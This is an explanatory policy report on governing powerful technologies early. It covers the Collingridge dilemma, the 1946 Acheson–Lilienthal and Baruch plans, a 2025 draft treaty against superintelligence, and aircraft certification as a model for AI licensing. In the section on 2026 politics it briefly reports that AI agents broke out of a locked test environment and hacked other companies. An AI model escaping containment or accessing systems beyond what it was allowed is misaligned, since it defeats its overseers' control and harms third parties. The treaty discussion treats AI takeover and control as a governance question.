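# Governing Powerful Technologies Before Private Companies Gain Leverage: International Control, Sandboxes, Caps and Audits

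## The problem of timing and the controls proposed

Governments that want to control a powerful new technology face a problem of timing. In its early years they could change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to decide what to change. By the time they understand the harms, firms, customers and whole industries have come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and policy writers still call it the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is most acute for dual-use technologies, which have both valuable civilian uses and seriously harmful ones, because too much control sacrifices large benefits and too little allows great harm. Nuclear fission, aviation, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are all dual-use technologies. Much of the current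 argument about AI concerns early control, meaning binding rules that take effect before anyone builds a technology or before its use becomes widespread.

Collingridge began from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have them and are able to change it. His example was the motor car. In 1908 designers and legislators could have altered it easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but altering the car means altering many things that have grown up around it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the argument using Collingridge's own labels, with the ignorance of 1908 as the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the rigidity of today as the "control horn".

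Part of that rigidity is entrenchment, where other technologies come to rely on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people who cite the dilemma usually neglect the other obstacles Collingridge described. One is competition, because rival firms or states race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Another is scale, because projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure may be economical to run but are slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, but he did not conclude the same about control. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they can easily correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and does little damage before someone reverses it.

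The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma alone would suggest. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody could predict every way an airliner or a nuclear power station might fail, but competent organisations ran these systems, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. Parson places AI among technologies that are much harder to control. They are so diffuse that their risks depend on what people decide to do with them, and so loosely defined that small technical changes can take them outside a legal boundary. That judgment predates today's large language models and may be too pessimistic about the most advanced ones, which come from a few companies with enormous computing budgets.

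*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the timing problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities grow quickly, evidence about risks arrives slowly, and policymakers may have to decide before they have it. It adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, a risk the Collingridge dilemma leaves out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards urgency, warning that the opportunity to establish effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

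### Where leverage comes from

While a government waits for evidence, the companies that own a technology may gain leverage, which is the power to make others accept your terms because they depend on what you control or cannot match it. Leverage can come from being the only one with a capability, from other people's dependence, or from political influence, and a remedy for one source may do nothing about the others.

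Sole possession of a capability gives a company or state bargaining power from the first day, even without customers. This is why governments care about it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* places AI in a line of technologies over which states have competed, after naval power, nuclear weapons and space technology. In AI, the gap between the leaders and everyone else is partly hidden. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Few outsiders can build their own to check, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

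Dependence, by contrast, grows with use. A 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of how much leverage it provides. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A judge blocked the designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A week later a senior official insisted that it still stood, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) records. The department's chief technology officer had already said in June that it had completed roughly two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reported. A private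 company did try to set terms for a military, and its terms were restraints, but the department was not captive because it could switch to other technology. Dependence gives leverage in proportion to the time and cost of leaving.

Companies can use political spending to influence the rules that govern them. In the 2026 US midterm elections, AI companies' backers funded super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The backers aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two leading networks, one of them critical of the industry's campaign against regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex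 Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost. The industry's spending was less effective in November, when most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Dependence can also turn into political influence. *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a loop in which technology firms supply the systems the US government runs on, use that position to shape later policy and procurement, and so become harder to remove. If the loop is real, a government that waits loses not only time but some of its ability to act.

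### What each control is for

The proposals draw on a few tools. The table defines the terms as they are used throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use technology | A technology with both valuable civilian uses and seriously harmful ones | Fertiliser that feeds crops and can also go into a bomb |
| Infrastructure | A technology on which so many people rely that withdrawing it would itself cause serious harm | Mains electricity |
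| Sandbox | An isolated setting in which people run something dangerous or untested so that its effects stay inside | A sealed glove box in a laboratory |
| Cap | A limit on inputs, such as uranium or computing power | A petrol ration |
| Rate limit | A limit on how fast people use, produce or improve something | A cash machine's daily withdrawal limit |
| Staged deployment | Release in steps, with wider use only after results from the step before | A learner's driving licence, then a test, then a full licence |
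| Audit | An examination, by someone other than the operator, of whether the operator kept to stated rules or made true claims | An outside accountant's check of a charity's books |

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets a firm test a product on limited terms under a regulator's supervision. The test may involve real customers.

Sandboxes address the difficulty of predicting harms. Testers look for harms in an isolated setting where they cannot spread, but how much the testers learn depends on how closely that setting resembles the outside world. For AI the resemblance is often poor. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as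 more reliable models.

Staged deployment responds to this gap. It exposes a product to real users, which yields knowledge that no sandbox can, while few people depend on the product and it is still easy to withdraw. It therefore addresses both sides of the dilemma, and of all the tools it comes closest to what Collingridge recommended. It also requires someone with the authority to halt the next stage.

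Audits can help with prediction in a narrower way, by giving regulators information that developers already have. AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and much of this never reaches regulators. But an auditor cannot report a danger that nobody has the means to detect.

Caps and rate limits address the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is established, but they do not reduce ignorance about its effects. A cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, would limit the scale that makes a technology so hard to correct. A rate limit gives harms time to appear before people depend too heavily on the technology. Either can also change who holds leverage. A cap that binds everyone may stop one company from pulling ahead, but a cap imposed after the leader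 has finished building protects its lead. None of the tools removes political influence, since companies can lobby the people who write and enforce the cap.

Each of these tools imposes burdens now to guard against a harm of unknown size, so Croy's criticism of Collingridge applies to them. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. A society can't use Collingridge's principle to decide how much correctability it needs without at least a rough forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said we cannot have. Croy adds that a less flexible course may be reasonable when a problem is urgent. Croy's modest solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree and, while knowledge is scarce, to make some of the options under development, though not necessarily all, easy to correct. The objection seems right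 as far as it goes, and it means that a case for early control has to include some claim about the likely harm as well as an appeal to uncertainty.

### How the precedents entered AI policy

People who want such forecasts have mostly looked to history. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Allen and Chan (2017) compared four earlier technologies that had transformed warfare: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. The lessons are mixed. Governments agreed by treaty in 1899 not to use aircraft as weapons, but they quickly abandoned the restraint, and air war came with the First World War. The United States, by contrast, gave up developing biological weapons after their falling cost and complexity changed where its own interest lay. The Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine shows the risk of commercial sales. Britain sold it to the Soviet Union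 after the Second World War, and a Soviet derivative powered the MiG-15 fighters that flew against Western pilots in Korea. In all four cases, safety improved when a government set up and properly funded a formal organisation for it.

Allen and Chan concluded that outright bans on AI in national security were unrealistic and that governments should aim to manage it safely. But they were writing for the US government, and the first of their three goals was to preserve American technological leadership. Only one of their 11 recommendations concerned treaties, and it was for officials to study which AI applications the United States should seek to restrict.

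The idea of an international body reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. His is the best-known appeal to nuclear history, though the new body would oversee his own company. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, cautions against expecting too much from the comparison. The agency was created more than a decade after the Second World War, its founders were competing for leadership as well as managing risk, and it was given the controls that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

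*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, found by searching academic databases and the web. They cover four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear case is useful as more than a template. It is a source of concepts such as deterrence, which some authors have adapted into a scheme in which rival states threaten one another's AI infrastructure. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Finally, it makes radical proposals easier to consider. Because statesmen once seriously discussed surrendering the bomb to an international authority, a scholar can propose an international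 monopoly over AI computing power and have the idea considered.

The nuclear institutions do much worse as templates. Most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because software is harder to find and count than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Röhrlich thinks even this account of Hiroshima is too simple. Hatz found authors fairly optimistic, however, about adapting the methods of nuclear and aviation safety to domestic regulation. Hatz's review included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it cannot show whether another precedent would have taught more. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took its approach largely from product-safety law.

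States controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI, a difference that matters especially for leverage. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence of whether governments can restrain one another than of whether they can restrain a company.

### Three positions

Advocates of international control want a body accountable to several states to own, prohibit or supervise the most dangerous work before anyone completes it, because whoever finishes first will have little reason to give up the advantage. Advocates of licensing would let companies build a product but not release it until a regulator approves it, just as an aircraft design needs type certification before aircraft of that design may carry passengers. Opponents of early control argue that rules written in ignorance will mostly miss the real harms, delay the benefits and protect the leading firms.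 They want governments to wait for evidence and regulate actual uses.

Evidence can test the claims behind each position. International control does little good if inspectors cannot detect violations in time to stop them, or if in the past it has merely moved leverage from companies to the strongest states. The case for licensing depends on what regulators can learn about a product from audits, sandboxes and staged release before society relies on it, and on whether caps and rate limits can slow the pace in the meantime. The case for waiting depends on whether governments can still impose control once people rely on the technology.

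## The case for international control before the technology is built

The argument for putting a dangerous technology under international control before states or companies can exploit it is 80 years old, and its most careful version concerns uranium. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five advisers how the world might keep atomic energy from becoming a weapon. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who headed a federal power agency. Seven weeks later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international authority, rather than any country, should own every uranium mine and every plant that makes material for bombs.

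### Why the board gave up on inspection

In 1945 most people who wanted to "outlaw" the bomb assumed that countries would promise not to build one and that inspectors would check whether they kept the promise. The five board members started from the same assumption and unanimously abandoned it.

Atomic power and atomic bombs need the same ore, the same refining and much of the same plant, so a peaceful programme stays peaceful only as long as the government running it keeps its word. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from mine to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and they would have to understand each plant as well as its operators did. The board doubted that a body that only inspected could keep this up. Its staff would make no discoveries of their own, and operators who meant to cheat would hide theirs, so the inspectors could not search intelligently for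 a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

Staffing the inspections also looked difficult. For one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, the board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. Board members thought that able people would not want a career looking for evidence of bad faith, and that Americans would find foreign inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would.

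National rivalry worried the board most. Each inspection would be an official challenge to a country's honesty in front of its own citizens. The fear of cheating that inspection was supposed to calm could also lead a government to start a secret programme of its own. Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspectors could not cope, however great their technical skill, as long as governments could lawfully run dangerous plants. They still regarded inspection as vital, but only after something else had made the inspectors' task much smaller.

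### Ownership and the "red light"

Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits are rare, so whoever controlled uranium, along with thorium, which can yield bomb material once some uranium is available, would control the whole field. The board therefore classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the ore, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and assembling the weapon. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on all dangerous activities, including research on explosives. Countries and private firms could carry out safe activities under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors.

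If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. An inspector then doesn't have to find out what each mine's output is for, as he would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The board called the mere opening of an unauthorized mine a "red light". A single hidden mine might escape notice, but the board thought nobody could conceal the whole path from mine to bomb, because it required so many large and unusual undertakings.

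The authority would also know what to look for, because its own scientists would be doing the most advanced work. The board expected research and development to attract better staff than policing could. An engineer who visited a licensed reactor to give technical advice would learn more about it than a hostile inspector would.

The remaining danger was that a country might seize the authority's plants on its territory. The board thought any UN guard could be little more than a token, so it relied on spreading the authority's mines, plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized the local ones would then gain no advantage over others with similar plants inside their own borders. Other nations would also know from the seizure that the government was preparing for war, while they still had time to respond. The board estimated that it would take two or three years to make a few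 weapons from material taken from a licensed power reactor.

That last estimate was too hopeful because it relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, or mixing it with other material to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible. The board had warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move and that the authority would have to keep redrawing it, but some of the activities it proposed to leave under national control were more dangerous than its members knew.

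### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and in June 1946 he proposed a tougher version. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States disclosed nothing comparable.

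Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted and then withdraw having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

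The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the Americans would disarm before any system of control had been shown to work. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Baruch objected most to the veto, but critics including Acheson thought it hardly mattered, because if control broke down, cooperation at the UN would too, and other countries would do as they saw fit.

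In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had usually predicted that this would take 20 years. The world had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

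By the standard of today's advocates, the plan came late because one country already had the bomb. In 1944, about a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. Bohr thought the meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but it mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Bohr had not worked out any details of verification or the steps towards control, so nobody can say that an earlier attempt would have succeeded.

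### Why the support proved thin

In early 1946, international control was official US policy and had the backing of scientists and a shocked public, but Zaidi and Dafoe found that much of this support was tentative or cynical. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the inquiry partly to keep atomic policy inside his department. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress found him acceptable, and soon regretted it. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required substantial American concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 considerably reduced public support. By the middle of that year the administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and in 1947 even Oppenheimer asked the US delegate to withdraw from the talks.

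The Soviet Union was no more willing. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project.

Better diplomacy would probably not have brought the two sides to agreement. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and any sequence of steps would have favoured one side until it was complete. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the negotiations would have failed even if some of the obstacles had been removed. They also warn against reading too much into the outcome, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. The episode shows how hard agreement can be even after the destruction of two cities, but it is poor evidence about whether an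 international authority would work, because nobody ever set one up.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The closest modern counterpart is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which doubts that anyone can yet control AI much more capable than people. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want no one to build it until researchers know how to do so safely, which may take decades. They argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify such a ban, and note that many experts put the chance at around that level.

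Proponents of a halt want it to come early because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Before such a model exists, governments need only control training, which takes thousands of expensive chips. Once one exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require much more intrusive measures. Proponents apply the same reasoning to AI that could do much of the work of AI research.

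The halt must also be international. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a coalition open to all states and led by the United States and China through an Executive Council. At first, those two countries would be the council's only members. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body that administers the treaty.

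The drafters set their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training compute, and in multiples of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved methods only |
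| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and roughly two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster in their territory and move it to a declared site, and they would need permission to move chips after that.

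These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the threshold amount of computing to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for error. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as evidence that states sometimes accept limits below what they already have.

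Because better algorithms can make up for less hardware, the treaty would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The drafters believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. The technical body could allow exceptions for products such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

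Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If these measures failed, members could use other means to disrupt the work. One reason to gather chips into known sites is that other countries could disable them there. The drafters consider even one superintelligence built outside the treaty about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and want governments to respond accordingly.

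The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows from the 1946 plan the idea that unauthorized activity is itself a warning sign. Anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a training run is for. The two plans otherwise differ sharply. The 1946 board wanted the international authority to do the dangerous research itself, so that its inspectors would never fall behind. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors who do not build anything, and try to keep the science from outpacing them by prohibiting it. The board also proposed spreading plants among nations so that seizing one would bring no advantage. Under the 2025 draft, a government that broke the treaty would already have working chips on its own soil, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might then move quickly, leaving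 others little time to act.

They acknowledge other weaknesses too. They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, because neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, then adding restrictions as political will grows. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would gradually stop being a real constraint. A new way of building AI that needed far fewer chips could defeat the scheme entirely. They judged that the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately, but would become less reliable the longer governments waited.

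Their hope for political will rests on the claim that a country that won the race to superintelligence would lose control of it and die with everyone else. There was no equivalent claim in 1946, because the country that won the race for the bomb gained a weapon. A leader who accepted the claim would have no reason to cheat, but one who doubted it would see a very large prize. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The case for the treaty therefore depends heavily on whether governments come to believe in the danger before they see it.

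The drafters also answer the charge that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments, with an argument for the treaty that concerns the leverage of companies as much as safety. They accept that officials could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because a private company that managed to build a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

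### Belfield's milder design

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on nuclear history to propose that companies keep building the most advanced models under supervision that increases in steps, rather than halt. National regulators would first require notice of the largest training runs, and later a risk assessment, and perhaps approval, before each one. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then align the national systems and monitor them. It would grow out of existing cooperation between government AI safety institutes and, like the IAEA, would promote peaceful uses as well as check for dangerous ones.

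Restricting access to chips would put pressure on countries to join. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. Belfield thinks this could work better than nuclear export controls, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

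Belfield treated 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it as the technology advanced. The 2025 draft would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that level.

The proposal closest in spirit to the 1946 board's is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs at shared, secure facilities. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate than a race between technology giants or single nations. The project would put the work under several governments, as the board wanted, but all of them would be allies. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase, so a rival outside the project might reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race.

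Belfield's path requires less of governments at each step, and some of the early steps already existed when he wrote, but completing it may still take decades. Like the draft treaty, it also depends on AI progress continuing to require huge quantities of chips. Belfield says that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case. Gradual supervision does not address the concern that building the next model may be fatal, but for anyone who doubts that danger, it has the advantage of preserving AI's benefits while the institutions grow.

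### Does early control freeze the leader's advantage?

Countries that are behind can object to all these plans on the grounds that the leader proposes rules after getting ahead and then keeps what it has. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained in 1946 that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

The final chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* partly supports *Pravda*'s claim. Once the authority was fully operating, no country would own atomic weapons or the means of making them. This would end the American monopoly, which the board thought would disappear within 5 to 20 years anyway. During the transition, however, the plants and the bombs would stay in the United States, and the board assured American readers that if the plan collapsed midway "we shall be in a favorable position". The board treated the timetable as a matter for negotiation, separate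 from whether the system would work, but the order of the steps was one of the main obstacles to agreement between the two sides.

The 2025 draft partly addresses the complaint. Its limit on training is below what the leading companies have already done, so they could not extend their lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. But existing models would remain in use, and newcomers could not lawfully train models to match them, so the companies that built them could keep selling them with little new competition. Some of these models are open for anyone to download, which reduces that advantage but does not eliminate it.

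The imbalance would be plainer among states. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse any medium-sized training run in any member country, and no other government would initially have a vote. Belfield's plan gives similar power to whoever controls the chip supply. So the objection has force even where control binds the leader, because a treaty may reduce companies' leverage over governments while increasing two governments' leverage over everyone else. The drafters would say that preventing extinction justifies this, and they are right if the danger is what they think it is, but countries that do not share their estimate have less reason to agree.

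### The politics in 2026

In July 2026 people inside the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow down. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

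The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The request is modest, but the tools would be useful to almost any version of international control, since governments cannot enforce a limit they cannot check.

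Competition between the companies helps to explain why their staff turned to a government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) set the letter in this context. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

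The letter also said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Scher and colleagues meant their halt to come before AI reached that point. If the companies are right, the less burdensome form of control that the drafters had in mind, which restricts training but not the use of existing models, may soon be insufficient. The events of 1946 are also a reason for caution about the signatures. Influential supporters can put a radical idea on the agenda, but Baruch's team dropped its own radical idea as soon as it began to require real concessions. The letter has not yet required any concessions from the companies.

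During the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

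Guterres asked for much less than the 1946 board had, and nothing in his proposals would stop anyone from building a more powerful system. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), put the number of delegates at more than 250 and quoted him as saying that no single model would suit every country.

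Many participants at the summit wanted more access to AI as well as more safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, but they also proposed regional pools of chips for countries that have few. The summit's closing document called for more investment in AI across the Global South. A treaty that let American and Chinese inspectors block a training run in Barbados would be hard to reconcile with Mottley's demand.

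Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a similar case from 1945, when Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed international control to the Cabinet just before he retired, at little risk to himself. They suggest looking to departing officials for more idealistic policies.

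## The case for licensing before release, on the model of aircraft

Licensing before release requires less foresight than a halt, because the regulator examines a finished product rather than predicting a future one. It also lets the regulator act while it has the most leverage. A company that cannot sell without approval has a reason to share what it knows, and the product does not yet have customers who depend on it and would fight to keep it.

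Advocates of licensing usually cite airliners as a precedent. For a century, regulators have kept new designs out of service until they approved them, and the industry has become very safe and very large as a result.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, for a small Buhl biplane, 24 years after the Wright brothers first flew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now certifies designs, first agrees with the manufacturer on which rules a new design must meet. These are normally the safety rules in force when the company applies. If the design has a feature that regulators did not foresee when they wrote the rules, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it, as it did for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. The FAA and the manufacturer also agree on how the company will show that the design meets each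 rule, whether by calculation, simulation or physical test.

The tests include loading the wings to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service and evacuating a full cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The company's pilots fly the prototype first, and FAA pilots then fly it to check the results. The FAA issues the type certificate only after the company has shown that the design meets the agreed rules.

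That certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production approval, for which it must show that its factory can build aircraft that match the design. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness before it carries anyone.

Supervision continues for as long as the aircraft fly. Manufacturers must report serious faults, and the FAA can order owners to inspect or replace a part, or ground the whole fleet. After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, looks for the cause. It cannot make rules, but it can freely criticise both the FAA and the manufacturer, and its findings often lead to rules that later designs must meet. The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, a weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed.

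### One failure in a billion hours

Under the FAA's rules for large airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as an average of no more than one such failure in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single fault be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Regulators derived the figure from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the allowance equally among them. The target therefore applies to each type of failure, and the target for the aircraft as a whole is 100 times less strict.

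Engineers calculate this from the failure rates of parts because they can't test it by flying. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the failure rates and on whether the systems really are independent.

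The Boeing 787's batteries show that certification can fail when the estimates behind it are wrong. Boeing's safety assessment had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the American 787s, and other regulators did the same. Nobody died, and the aircraft returned to service about three months later with a redesigned battery installation. The fault had got through certification, but continued monitoring caught it while only about 50 of the aircraft were in service.

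Regulators require stricter development processes for an airliner's software as the consequences of an error get worse. They do not assign the software a failure rate, because they have no way to estimate how many errors remain in it. Aviation's famous failure rate therefore covers only failures whose frequency engineers can estimate.

### The international layer

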